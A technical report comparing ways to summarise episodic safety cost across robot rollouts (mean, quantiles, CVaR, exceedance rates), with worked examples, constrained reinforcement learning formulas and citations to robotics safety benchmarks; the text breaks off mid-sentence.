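# Measuring the tail of episodic safety cost across robot rollouts

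## From one robot run to one safety number

Episodic safety cost measures how much unsafe behaviour occurs in one rollout, or episode, which is a complete run of a robot from a starting state to termination or a time limit. Engineers use it to test a robot's policy, the program that picks the robot's next action from its sensor readings. Today the policy is usually a trained neural network. Engineers run it many times, mostly in a physics simulator, assign a cost to every unsafe moment, and add up the costs within each rollout. A hundred rollouts give a hundred totals, which then have to be reduced to one number that engineers can report in a table or compare with a safety limit.

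Researchers usually report the average cost per run. The average can look acceptable when most runs are harmless and a few are very dangerous. Those few are the tail of the cost distribution. Other summaries of the same runs' total costs are affected by the tail quite differently, and researchers disagree about which to report. Reporting the average comes from safe reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error to earn reward while keeping its expected cost under a budget. The practice has since spread to a newer kind of robot policy, whose safety is harder to judge without running it.

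### Why the robot has to run

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy maps camera images and a language instruction directly to robot actions. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) notes that these models draw on the broad knowledge of pretrained vision-language networks but are still trained mainly to predict actions or imitate recorded movements. The policy outputs a stream of arm and gripper commands, without a statement of intent that could be inspected. The benchmark *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) measures refusals in a separate track, where the model looks at a still scene and judges whether an instruction is safe to carry out, but a correct judgment does not show what the arm would do.

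A robot that fails to finish a hazardous task may lack the skill to do it rather than be avoiding the hazard. Chen and colleagues therefore log which of three stages each rollout reaches: attempt, when the gripper comes within 10 centimetres of the relevant object; commitment, when the robot or the object it is moving reaches a nearly irreversible position; and completion. A rollout in which the policy makes the dangerous motion but drops the object on the way still counts as a commitment.

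Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, let one policy begin a forbidden task and then handed control to another policy trained to suppress that task. Some of the suppressed policies never switched on a stove from the normal starting state, but switched it on in every episode after a mid-task handover. In a separate test with a planted attack behaviour, one suppression method cut completion of the attack to zero, but 40% of episodes still contained a physical incident such as a dropped object. Scoring therefore has to cover the whole rollout, because task completion is a poor guide to safety.

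### Adding up one run

At every time step t the simulator computes a cost c_t, which is zero when nothing is wrong. In Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *Safety-Gymnasium*, a widely used test suite for safe reinforcement learning, a robot incurs cost when it enters a hazard zone, hits a pillar, or touches or shifts a fragile vase. For a simulated hand, one rule sets the cost to 1 whenever a forefinger joint bends outside the range from −10° to 10°. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, who work with this suite, define the episodic cost as the plain sum over the T steps of the rollout:

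$$C = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_t$$

Costs are not discounted, so an unsafe step late in the run counts as much as an early one. Training algorithms commonly discount later costs, which is one reason a cost estimate made during training can differ from the evaluated figure. The rollouts last up to 1,000 steps, and the cost budget d, the allowed episodic cost, is 25. In the walking and running tasks, each step over the speed limit costs 1, so the budget allows 25 speeding steps, or 2.5% of a full-length run. In the navigation tasks, several kinds of violation can happen at once, and their costs add up.

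The benchmark *CRAX* (2026) mixes binary costs with costs that grow as the robot goes deeper into a hazard region or rises further above a height threshold. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) computes a margin for each type of hazard, such as the allowed contact force minus the measured force. Cost starts to accumulate when the margin drops below a warning level, before any limit is broken, so a rollout with no violations can have a positive episodic cost. Interpreting a total of 40 therefore requires knowing the per-step rule that produced it.

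Summing also discards how the cost was spread across the steps of a run. Ten steps at cost 10 and a hundred steps at cost 1 both total 100. Lyu and colleagues therefore also report risk exposure time, which counts the steps spent below any warning level and so distinguishes a brief spike from long exposure.

The safety number also depends on the rule for ending a rollout. *LIBERO-Safety* stops a physical-safety episode at the first violation and records a failure. Safety cost can't accumulate after that, so the benchmark gives a pass rate but doesn't measure how bad the run would have become.

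### Why one policy gives many costs

The total safety cost changes from one rollout to the next, even when the policy is fixed. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, treat the cost of a rollout as a random variable and the simulator as an elaborate random number generator. The randomness can come from the starting state, the dynamics (how the world responds to an action), and physical parameters such as friction or an object's mass. The scene's layout, its objects and the robot's starting position may also vary between rollouts. Many policies also choose their actions at random from a probability distribution.

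Experiments differ in which sources of randomness they include. Vincent and colleagues checked their statistics on simulated runners and swimmers with deterministic dynamics, and all the variation came from the starting state. Tetteh and Fleming turn off action sampling and draw a new task layout at each reset. A cost distribution depends on both the policy and the test set-up, so a different set of scenes can change the tail even when the network stays the same.

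*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of a toy maze in which a robot can take a long route with a fixed cost of 4, or a short route past a spot where a guard sometimes stands. The short route costs 2 without the guard and 20 with it, and the robot cannot observe whether the guard is there. Suppose the guard is there in 10% of episodes. The short route then costs 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 on average, slightly less than the long route, even though it costs five times as much as the long route when the guard is there.

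### Six summaries of the same runs

Suppose twenty rollouts of one policy give these episodic costs, in order:

0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 4, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 15, 20, 29, 60, 130

The **mean** is 15, within a budget of 25. The **median**, the middle of the sorted list, is 4. The **90% quantile**, which finance calls value at risk (VaR), is the smallest cost that at least 90% of the rollouts do not exceed. Here it is the eighteenth value, 29. The **maximum** is 130.

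The **exceedance rate** is the fraction of rollouts whose cost is above a stated limit. Three of the twenty rollouts have a cost above 25, so the exceedance rate at that limit is 15%. The exceedance rate at a limit of zero is the violation rate, the fraction of rollouts with any cost. It is 60% here.

**Conditional value at risk** (CVaR), also known as expected shortfall, is the average cost of the worst fraction α of rollouts. The fraction α is the tail mass, and α = 0.1 means the costliest tenth. In this list that is two rollouts, with costs 60 and 130, and their average is 95. The general definition, in the form that Tetteh and Fleming use, is

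$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_C^{-1}(u)\,du$$

where F_C⁻¹(u) is the quantile at level u, the cost that a fraction u of rollouts does not exceed. The integral runs over all the quantiles from level 1 − α to the top and averages them. With n measured rollouts, sorted so that C₍₁₎ is the smallest cost and C₍ₙ₎ the largest, the estimate averages the worst k = αn of them:

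$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_{\alpha} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=n-k+1}^{n} C_{(i)}$$

Tetteh and Fleming run each policy 100 times and average the ten highest safety costs. When αn is not a whole number, the integral gives the rollout at the boundary a partial weight. With 25 rollouts and α = 0.1, the two highest costs count in full, the third counts half, and the sum is divided by 2.5.

CVaR equals the mean when α = 1 and the maximum when the tail contains only one rollout. It is never below the mean or the quantile at level 1 − α. Vincent and colleagues point out that either the mean or the quantile can be larger.

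### Two policies with the same mean

Policy A has a safety cost of 10 in every run. Policy B, an example from Tetteh and Fleming, has a safety cost of 0 in 90 of 100 runs and 100 in the other ten. The table compares them with the twenty rollouts above.

| Summary | Twenty rollouts | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Median | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| 90% quantile | 29 | 10 | 0 |
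| CVaR at α = 0.1 | 95 | 10 | 100 |
| Exceedance rate, limit 25 | 15% | 0% | 10% |
| Violation rate | 60% | 100% | 10% |
| Maximum | 130 | 10 | 100 |

With a budget of 25, the mean does not distinguish policy A from policy B. The median, 90% quantile and violation rate favour B, while the CVaR, maximum and exceedance rate at 25 favour A. Tetteh and Fleming also apply the budget to the tail, calling a policy *tail-safe* when its CVaR at α = 0.1 is no greater than the budget d. Policy A is tail-safe, but policy B is not, because its tail cost is four times the budget.

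B's 90% quantile is zero because exactly 90 of its 100 runs have zero safety cost. One more bad run would raise the quantile from 0 to 100.

The same zero-cost runs can make a CVaR calculation wrong. Many papers loosely describe CVaR as the expected cost given that the cost is *at or above* the quantile. For policy B the quantile is 0, so every run is at or above it, and this description gives 10, the mean. The integral gives 100. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, warned of this problem in finance. The competing definitions agree for continuous losses but can differ when the distribution has jumps. Episodic cost distributions have many jumps, since the costs often count whole steps and many runs score exactly zero. The integral and the sorted-list estimate both avoid this error.

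Tail safety limits an average, so a policy can be tail-safe even if some runs go over budget. A policy with one run of cost 200 and 99 runs of cost 0 has a CVaR of 20 at α = 0.1 and passes. A policy can also stay within budget in most runs and still have an unsafe tail. Tetteh and Fleming trained a navigation policy with two hazards that stayed within budget in 94 of 100 runs but had a CVaR of 116. To produce that CVaR, the six runs over budget must have averaged at least 177. A policy they trained with a single hazard stayed within budget in only 90 runs but had a CVaR of 41.

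### Three meanings of "worst"

Papers on robot safety use "worst case" for a moment, for a run and for a trained policy.

The severity index in *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is based on the worst moment in each rollout. Fan, Xu and colleagues object that a yes-or-no verdict treats a contact of 201 newtons against a 200-newton ceiling the same as an impact of 500. They score each violation by its depth and keep only the deepest one in the rollout. For contact force, the scale runs from 0 at 200 newtons to 1 at 400 and above, so the 201-newton touch scores 0.005 and the 500-newton impact scores 1. The score ignores duration, so a rollout with one step at 500 newtons scores higher than one with 300 steps at 201. A binary cost per step ranks them the other way round, with episodic costs of 1 and 300. The published index averages these worst-moment scores over rollouts, so a policy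 scoring 0.1 in every rollout gets the same index as a policy scoring 1 in one rollout out of ten and 0 in the rest.

The worst *runs of a policy* are what CVaR and the maximum describe when the inputs are episodic costs from one fixed policy.

The worst *policy among training seeds* reflects how reliably a training method works. A training seed sets the random choices in one training run, and each seed yields a different policy. Tetteh and Fleming trained five policies with the same method on a simulated two-legged walker. The five CVaR figures averaged 10.7, far below the budget of 25. Four policies were tail-safe, but the fifth, at 28.3, was not. Tetteh and Fleming count a method as safe only if every seed passes, so the method failed on that task.

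*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) gives the last two senses separate names. "Risk across runs" is CVaR over the final performance of several training runs, and "risk across fixed-policy rollouts" is CVaR over repeated rollouts after training. The first name can be confusing because "run" there means a training run. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) still uses the rollout measure.

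The ± sign in a results table also needs careful reading. *ShieldVLA* (2026) reports the mean total safety cost per episode, from 200 episodes for each of three training seeds, with a standard deviation over the seeds. That deviation measures how much the three policies' averages differ, so it could be zero even if each policy had rare episodes with very high safety costs.

### Reading α in other papers

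In this report, α is the tail mass, so a smaller α restricts CVaR to a smaller group of rollouts with higher costs. Others index CVaR by the quantile level, 1 − α. Vincent and colleagues call that level τ, so their CVaR at τ = 0.9 is CVaR at α = 0.1 here. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in their work on portfolio risk, use β for the probability level and α for the loss threshold.

McCarthy and colleagues use α in two ways in the same paper. Their definition of CVaR takes α as the tail mass, while their formula for estimating it takes α as the quantile level. The two readings agree at α = 0.5, but at α = 0.25 the first averages the worst quarter of outcomes and the second averages the worst three quarters. On one navigation task, their tables give the baseline policy a mean cost of 15.5, a CVaR of 25.4 at α = 0.5 and a CVaR of 31.0 at α = 0.25. CVaR rises as α falls, so α in the tables is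 the tail mass.

Another mistake is to average the wrong tail. Chan and colleagues measure performance, where low is bad, so their CVaR averages the *lower* tail. Applying that formula to policy B's costs would average its ten safest runs and give 0. Flipping the sign of the costs fixes this, but using reward instead of cost does not, because the runs with the least reward are not necessarily the dangerous ones. A robot that never leaves its starting position may earn almost no reward and violate no safety constraints.

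## The case for reporting the mean

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning report the mean episodic cost because it is the quantity their training methods constrain. They usually model a task as a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP). At each step t the policy collects a reward r_t and incurs a cost c_t, and it has to keep its expected total cost within the budget d. *ShieldVLA* gives the objective as

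$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} c_t\Big]\le d$$

where π is the policy, the expectation averages over its rollouts, and γ discounts later steps. With γ = 1 the constrained quantity is exactly the mean episodic cost.

The standard way to solve the problem is to put a price on cost. The price is a Lagrange multiplier λ, and the constrained problem becomes

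$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}(r_t-\lambda c_t)\Big]+\lambda d$$

Because the mean is used, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem for any fixed λ, with reward r_t − λc_t, and existing algorithms can work on it one step at a time. A quantile or CVaR can't be split into a fixed cost per step, because whether a run with a collision at step 500 is among the costliest tenth depends on everything else that happens in the run.

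### How the multiplier responds

Training adjusts the price as it goes. After each batch of rollouts with average episodic cost C̄, the usual update is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\bar C-d)\big)$$

where η is a small learning rate. The price rises when the average is over budget and falls when it is under. *ShieldVLA* applies its safety penalty only in states that a learned critic flags as unsafe, but it sets the strength of that penalty with the same kind of update, driven by the mean cost per episode.

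Policy A costs 10 in every run, while policy B costs 100 in a tenth of its runs and nothing in the rest. Both average 10, so with a budget of 25 the expected change in λ is −15η for each, before the floor at zero applies. The penalty therefore relaxes under policy B even though a tenth of its runs cost four times the budget. If A and B also earn the same reward, the undiscounted Lagrangian has the same value for both at every λ, so the objective does not favor either policy.

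In practice, B makes the multiplier noisier. In batches of 20 rollouts, B's average cost has a standard deviation of 6.7 and exceeds 25 in about 1% of batches, which briefly raises the multiplier. These increases come from sampling noise and are rarer with larger batches.

### Adding up harm across a fleet

A defender of the mean can say that A and B deserve the same treatment because they do the same total harm. Over 10,000 runs, the expected total cost is 100,000 for either policy. Policy A's total is always exactly 100,000, while policy B's has a standard deviation of 3,000, or 3%, if the runs are independent. An operator with a large fleet who wants to predict next month's breakages can use the mean and ignore the rest of the distribution.

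The expected total is right even when runs are not independent, for example when one software fault affects many robots on the same day, although the actual total then varies more. An operator can also combine means across sites. Suppose 5% of runs at one site and 15% at another cost 100, and the rest cost nothing. The two means are 5 and 15, and with equal numbers of runs the fleet's mean is 10. The CVaRs at α = 0.1 are 50 and 100, but the pooled runs have a CVaR of 100, which the operator could not calculate from the two site CVaRs alone.

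All of this assumes that the robots will operate under the test conditions, and the mean can shift a good deal when they don't. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) found that a simulated four-legged walker's mean cost rose from 29.78 to 48.75 when they added small bounded errors to its observations.

The mean is also easy to estimate. With 100 rollouts, it uses all 100 costs, while CVaR at α = 0.1 averages only the ten highest. The standard error of the mean is the standard deviation of the costs divided by √n, which is 3 for policy B after 100 rollouts. The mean doesn't require a choice of tail mass or cost limit, so two laboratories that use the same cost rule and scenes can compare their results directly.

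Because cost is never negative, the mean even puts a ceiling on the tail. The costliest fraction α of runs contributes α times CVaR to the mean, and the other runs contribute at least zero, so

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C)\le \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{\alpha}$$

A policy with a true mean of 2.5 or less is therefore tail-safe at α = 0.1 with a budget of 25. An engineer could get tail safety from an ordinary CMDP method by tightening the budget tenfold, but this rejects some safe policies. Policy A would fail the tighter budget even though its worst run has a cost of only 10.

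### What VLA papers average

Papers on vision-language-action policies follow the same practice. *OOPSIEVERSE* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) introduces a household benchmark that tracks damage to objects and to the robot. Each tracked object starts with a health of 100 and loses health through hard contact, heat, cold or liquid. The table compares the paper's reporting with that of two papers from the previous section.

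| Paper | Figure averaged | Episodes | Spread reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ShieldVLA* | Total safety cost | 200 per environment | Standard deviation over 3 training seeds |
| Lyu and colleagues | Normalised total safety cost | 50 per model, task and setting, across 3 seeds | None |
| Balaji and colleagues | Health of the environment | 30 per task | None |

*ShieldVLA* reports no tail statistic in its main results, and the other two papers report none in their text or tables. The count of 30 episodes for Balaji and colleagues is the one they state, but every percentage in their results table for the VLA policy GR00T is a multiple of 4, which fits 25 episodes and not 30.

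Readers can recover some of the missing information from other columns in these papers. In one *ShieldVLA* environment, a wheeled robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step it spends inside the area of a cylindrical obstacle. A step lasts a tenth of a second, so the reported mean of 6.90 corresponds to about 0.7 seconds inside the obstacle per run. But 54% of the runs reached the goal without any violation, so the cost came from at most 46% of the runs, which must have averaged at least 15. SafeVLA, an earlier method that trains with a Lagrangian, had a mean of 14.6 and reached the goal without a violation in 34% of runs, so its costly runs averaged at least 22.

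In Balaji and colleagues' microwave-door test, GR00T opened the door in 92% of runs but did so without damage in only 4%. The average health was 33.55, but that doesn't show whether most runs lost about two thirds of their health or some lost nearly all of it.

The mean may be enough for ranking policies. Lyu and colleagues report exact results for four policies, with mean costs of 0.18, 0.29, 0.34 and 0.39. Adding unsafe successes to unsafe failures gives the share of episodes with a hard violation, which is 21%, 36%, 42% and 49% respectively, so both measures rank the four policies the same way. Lyu and colleagues also vary the scene, the instruction and the camera image separately, as the benchmark *VLA-Arena* (2025) does, and use the change in mean cost to locate the source of a safety problem. Ordinary rewording of the instruction made little difference, while degraded images raised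 the cost before the success rate had fully collapsed.

### Comparing two means with fewer rollouts

Averages from 30 or 50 rollouts are noisy, and robotics papers often leave out whether a difference between two of them is statistically sound. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, supply a test that works for any score with known limits. They rescale the score to lie between 0 and 1, run the old and new policies in pairs, and keep a running total of evidence X that starts at 1. After each pair,

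$$X \leftarrow X\cdot\big(1+\xi\,(r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}})\big)$$

where r is a rollout's score and ξ, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly one pair counts. The evaluator can tune ξ from earlier pairs but has to fix it before running the next one. If the new policy is no better on average, X has no tendency to grow, and a theorem known as Ville's inequality limits the chance that it ever reaches 20 to 1 in 20. An evaluator who accepts a 5% risk of a false positive can therefore check after every pair and stop as soon as X reaches 20. With ξ = 0.5 and a steady advantage of 0.4, that takes 17 pairs.

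Snyder and colleagues replayed existing evaluations that compared a pretrained manipulation policy with policies trained from scratch for single tasks. Their test, which scored partial progress on each task, used 598 of the 2,000 available simulated rollouts, including 400 on one task where it never reached a decision. On real robots it used 286 of 500. The best test that scored only success or failure needed 1,280 rollouts in simulation and 376 on real robots.

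Those experiments score task progress, and others in the paper score reward. Safety cost would also qualify, after dividing by the highest possible cost and reversing the sign, but it may be a less favourable case. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, each with a cost of at most 1, and two policies have mean episode costs of 20 and 10. The difference after rescaling is 0.01. X then grows by at most about 1% per pair, so it takes around 300 pairs on average to reach 20, even if the costs barely vary.

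The guarantee covers only means. Policies A and B have equal means, so an evaluator has at most a 5% chance of ever declaring A safer than B, no matter how many rollouts they run.

### Certifying a mean cost

GS and colleagues consider a buyer who receives a policy from a vendor and can query it but not inspect it. They trained one policy with each of four algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks, then ran 10,000 rollouts of every policy in every test condition, including sensor noise, actuator noise and, for one task, changed physics. From the rollouts they compute an upper bound on the true mean cost using Hoeffding's inequality:

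$$\mathbb{E}[C]\ \le\ \bar C + b\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Here N is the number of rollouts, b is the highest possible episodic cost, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. The bound is distribution-free, meaning it assumes no particular shape for the costs, but it is loose. With b = 1,000 and 90% confidence across nine test conditions at once, the added margin is 15, so a measured mean of 28.88 on the car-driving task gives an upper bound of 43.88. Reducing the margin to 5 would take 90,000 rollouts. The ordinary standard error is usually much smaller (for policy B it would be 0.3 at this sample size), but using it for a confidence bound requires the average to be approximately normally distributed.

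GS and colleagues accept or reject a policy based on its failure rate, not the mean. They count a rollout as a failure if it misses the task goal or its safety cost exceeds 100, and they accept the policy if an exact upper bound on its failure rate is at most 5%. Certifying the failure rate can take far fewer rollouts than certifying the mean. At 90% confidence in a single test condition, 45 rollouts without a failure are enough, although a policy that fails in 4.4% of rollouts needs 2,275.

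Their results for TRPO-Lagrangian, an algorithm that uses a multiplier like the one above with a budget of 25, show how much the mean can leave open:

| Task | Mean cost | Runs costing over 100 | Runs failing for either reason | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four-legged walker) | 29.78 | 0% | 0.81% | Pass |
| Car | 28.88 | 3.00% | 4.60% | Fail |
| Point (simple mobile robot) | 29.28 | 2.09% | 2.87% | Pass |

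All three means are somewhat over the training budget and within one unit of each other. The policy with the highest mean has no runs above 100, while the one with the lowest has 300 in 10,000. The tasks are different, so the table can't show which policy to deploy, but a reader who saw only the means couldn't tell which policies have runs above 100.

A defender of the mean can point out that it doesn't require choosing a limit, while the verdict here depends on the limit of 100. Under small bounded disturbances, the average upper bound on the failure rate is 3% for the ant policy and 5% for the car policy. With a limit of 25, those figures become 80% and 46%, and the order reverses.

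### When harm grows faster than the count

Critics of the mean object that cost counts are a poor measure of harm. A robot that brushes a table for 100 steps may have the same episodic cost as one that presses on a person's hand for 100 steps. *ShieldVLA* starts from the premise that a single collision can do irreversible damage, and criticises Lagrangian methods for limiting cost only in expectation. Its results tables still report the mean, although its safety critic learns to predict the worst moment ahead.

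Suppose harm grows with the square of a run's cost. Policy A does 100 units of harm per run. Policy B does 10,000 units in a tenth of its runs and so averages 1,000 units per run, ten times as much as A at the same mean cost. Irreversible harm also weakens the fleet argument, because one serious injury may end the deployment before later harmless runs can balance it.

The natural reply is to keep the mean and change the cost. Balaji and colleagues give each object its own threshold and damage rate. At each step, mechanical damage is

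$$d_{\text{mech}}=\Lambda\,\max(\varepsilon-E,\ 0)$$

where ε is the effective load on the object, a weighted sum of impact and sustained forces, E is the load it can bear, and Λ is the damage per unit of excess load. A wineglass has a threshold of 15 and a rate of 100, so one unit of excess load uses up its full health of 100. A box of crackers has a threshold of 200 and a rate of 1, so the same excess removes a single point. In an appendix they sum the damage from all sources into an episodic cost and place it in a CMDP with a damage budget. Lyu and colleagues likewise charge more for deeper intrusions into a warning zone, and weight the types of hazard separately.

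In principle, the mean is enough to compare the safety of two policies. If the cost of a run measures how bad that run is, all things considered, then the policy with the lower mean is expected to do less harm, and a separate penalty for the tail would count the same harm twice.

Someone has to decide how many broken plates equal one burnt hand, and the ranking of policies may depend on that choice. Balaji and colleagues set their parameters manually, and they acknowledge that no single set suits every object and that their damage models are approximations. A per-step safety cost can also miss harm that depends on the whole run, unless the simulator records earlier damage. Their health score does this, and in one experiment they end the rollout with a large penalty when any object's health reaches zero.

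Even with a better cost, readers of a results table can't tell from the mean whether a robot causes frequent scratches or rare injuries, which matters to anyone deciding whether it needs a guard rail or a softer gripper. A better cost also makes the mean harder to estimate. Suppose one run in 1,000 injures someone and engineers assign that run a cost of 10,000, with every other run costing nothing. The true mean is 10. A test of 100 rollouts has a 90% chance of containing no injuries, which gives an estimated mean of zero. Otherwise, the estimate is at least 100. The Hoeffding margin at 10,000 rollouts also grows from 15 to 150, because the highest possible cost is now ten times larger.

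## The case for averaging the worst runs

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, ask whether a passenger would be happy to ride in an autonomous car after hearing that it does not crash on average. They think the mean is rarely a good basis for judging risk in such cases. They also find the worst case too strict, because a car that had to rule out every crash could never drive. CVaR lies between the two. Its advocates usually list the properties that any sensible measure of risk should have, then check which measures have them.

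### What a measure of risk should satisfy

The list comes from finance, where *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four properties and called a measure *coherent* if it has all of them. Majumdar and Pavone apply the four to robots and add two more from later work. They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that makes an owner deposit money before a robot starts work, to cover any damage it might cause. The risk ρ(C) is the size of that deposit, with the cost C expressed in money. A risk-neutral agency would ask for the mean cost, and a very cautious one for the highest possible cost.

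| Property | Requirement | Robot example |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If C ≤ C′ whatever happens, then ρ(C) ≤ ρ(C′) | A car that costs less than another in both sun and rain does not need a larger deposit |
| Translation invariance | ρ(C + k) = ρ(C) + k for a fixed cost k | A gripper that scuffs the table in every run, at a cost of 5, adds 5 to the deposit |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(bC) = bρ(C) for b ≥ 0 | Recording costs in cents instead of euros multiplies the deposit by 100 |
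| Subadditivity | ρ(C + C′) ≤ ρ(C) + ρ(C′) | Two robots working side by side need no more than their two separate deposits |
| Comonotone additivity | ρ(C + C′) = ρ(C) + ρ(C′) if the two costs rise and fall together | Two robots that always fail at the same time need both deposits in full |
| Law invariance | Equal cost distributions have equal risk | A robot that drops one cup in ten and a robot that scratches one door in ten need equal deposits if a cup and a scratch cost the same |

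The first four are the coherence properties. Some popular formulas fail even monotonicity, including one that adds the variance of the cost to its mean to penalise unpredictable behaviour. Majumdar and Pavone compare a controller that costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 under four equally likely disturbances with one that costs 2, 2, 3 or 4. The first controller never costs more than the second, but its mean plus variance is higher, at 3.75 against 3.44, because its costs are more spread out.

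CVaR has all six properties, but so do the mean and the maximum, so the axioms aren't enough to choose between CVaR and the mean. Majumdar and Pavone take a theorem from finance showing that every measure with the six properties is a weighted average of CVaRs at different values of α. Anyone who accepts the axioms therefore still has to decide how much weight to give the worst runs. For example, an agency could give equal weight to α = 1, which is the mean, and α = 0.1. It would then rate policy A, with its steady cost of 10, at 10, and policy B, with its occasional runs of 100, at 55.

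Another theorem gives a more practical reason to use CVaR. Every coherent measure equals the highest mean cost over some set of probability distributions. For CVaR at α = 0.1, the set contains every reweighting of the test runs that makes no outcome more than ten times as likely as it was in the test. Suppose policy B's costly runs all come from a tenth of the test scenes. A customer whose home always resembles those scenes would see a mean cost of 100, which is B's CVaR. CVaR therefore gives some protection when deployment has the same situations as the test in different proportions, but not when it has situations that were missing from the test.

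### Two hazards in one run

Quantiles have every property in the table except subadditivity. Suppose a household robot carries a drink from the kitchen to the sofa. In 6% of runs its base hits the door frame, which costs 100. In another 6%, independently, it spills the drink, which also costs 100. Each hazard on its own leaves 94% of runs at zero, so each has a 90% quantile of 0. The total cost of a run has this distribution:

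| Total cost | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.36% |
| 100 | 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 11.28% |
| 200 | 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36% |

Fewer than 90% of runs now have zero safety cost, so the 90% quantile of the total is 100. Two engineers who each tested one hazard would both report a quantile of 0, and their readers would have no warning of the combined figure.

CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0.06 × 100 / 0.1 = 60 for each hazard. For the total, the worst tenth of runs contains all the runs that cost 200, and runs that cost 100 fill the remaining 9.64%:

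$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}=\frac{0.0036\times 200+0.0964\times 100}{0.1}=103.6$$

This is less than 60 + 60 = 120, as subadditivity requires. The engineers could have added their two CVaRs to get a valid upper limit, even without knowing whether the hazards were independent. If a slippery floor caused both accidents in the same 6% of runs, the CVaR of the total would be exactly 120.

The result depends on counting only some of the runs that cost 100. They make up 11.28% of all runs, but only 9.64% fit in the tail. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, call this splitting the "atom" of probability at the quantile, and show that simpler definitions of CVaR are not coherent. The loose "at or above the quantile" definition from the first section gives 6 for each hazard but 103.1 for the total, which is much more than their sum of 12. Averaging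 only the runs above the quantile gives 200 for the total, because it leaves out every run that costs 100.

Quantiles also don't depend on how bad the runs beyond them are. Majumdar and Pavone compare a controller that costs 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, with one that costs 1, 1.99 or ten billion with the same probabilities. The 70% quantile is 2 for the first and 1.99 for the second, so the second looks better by that measure. The first looks better by CVaR at α = 0.3. They also note that in 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced VaR, a quantile, with CVaR in its guidelines for market risk.

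They are less sure that subadditivity suits every robot task. A humanoid may have one cost for leaning and another for looking away from a target, but it can't do one without the other, so it is unclear what a separate deposit for each would mean. The objection is weaker in safety tests where the simulator logs several types of hazard in the same rollouts, because the separate totals add up to the episodic cost. It is stronger when engineers test the hazards in different scenes. A robot may spill more often when it has to steer around a door frame than when it crosses an open room, in which case the two measured costs don't add up to the cost of the combined task.

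### Calculating the tail without finding it first

The definition of CVaR seems to require finding the quantile before averaging the runs beyond it. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed that a single minimisation does both. In terms of the tail mass α, their formula is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C)=\min_{q}\Big\{\,q+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-q,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

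In the formula, q can be thought of as money set aside for every run, with the part of a run's cost above q charged at 1/α times its size, or tenfold when α = 0.1. Raising q by one unit costs one unit in every run and saves 1/α units in each run that costs more than q. This lowers the average total as long as more than a fraction α of runs cost more than q, so the best q is the quantile at level 1 − α. The formula then adds to that quantile the average amount by which the worst runs exceed it, which gives their average cost.

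For measured rollouts, the expectation becomes an average over the runs. The twenty rollouts listed in the first section add up to 300, and their highest costs are 20, 29, 60 and 130. With α = 0.1 the expression is q plus half the summed excess over q:

| q | Value of the expression |
|---|---|
| 0 | 150 |
| 20 | 99.5 |
| 29 | 95 |
| 60 | 95 |
| 130 | 130 |

The minimum is 95, which matches the CVaR found earlier by averaging the two costliest runs. Every q from 29 to 60 gives this minimum, and 29 is the 90% quantile.

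Rockafellar and Uryasev wanted to use the formula to choose investments. They minimise over the portfolio and q together. With sampled returns, this becomes a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. If losses follow a normal distribution and the requirement on expected return is binding, minimising CVaR, VaR or variance leads to the same portfolio. Robot costs, with many zeros and a few very large totals, are far from normally distributed, so the choice of measure matters much more.

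CVaR can't be split into a fixed cost per step, but the formula also helps with this. Once q is fixed, the quantity to reduce is the mean of the cost above q. If the running total is added to the robot's state, each unit of cost can count as zero until the total passes q and in full after that, which makes this an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. In finance, the investor's problem is convex, so any local minimum is also the global one, but this isn't guaranteed when training a neural network.

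### When CVaR is just the mean rescaled

Setting q = 0 in the formula gives the mean cost divided by α, the weak upper bound on CVaR from the previous section. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) use this bound in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* to argue for constraining CVaR directly. With a budget of 25 and α = 0.1, a policy that satisfies the mean constraint could have a CVaR as high as 250.

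The same formula shows when CVaR reaches the ceiling. The value q = 0 is optimal when no more than a fraction α of runs have any cost at all. Then

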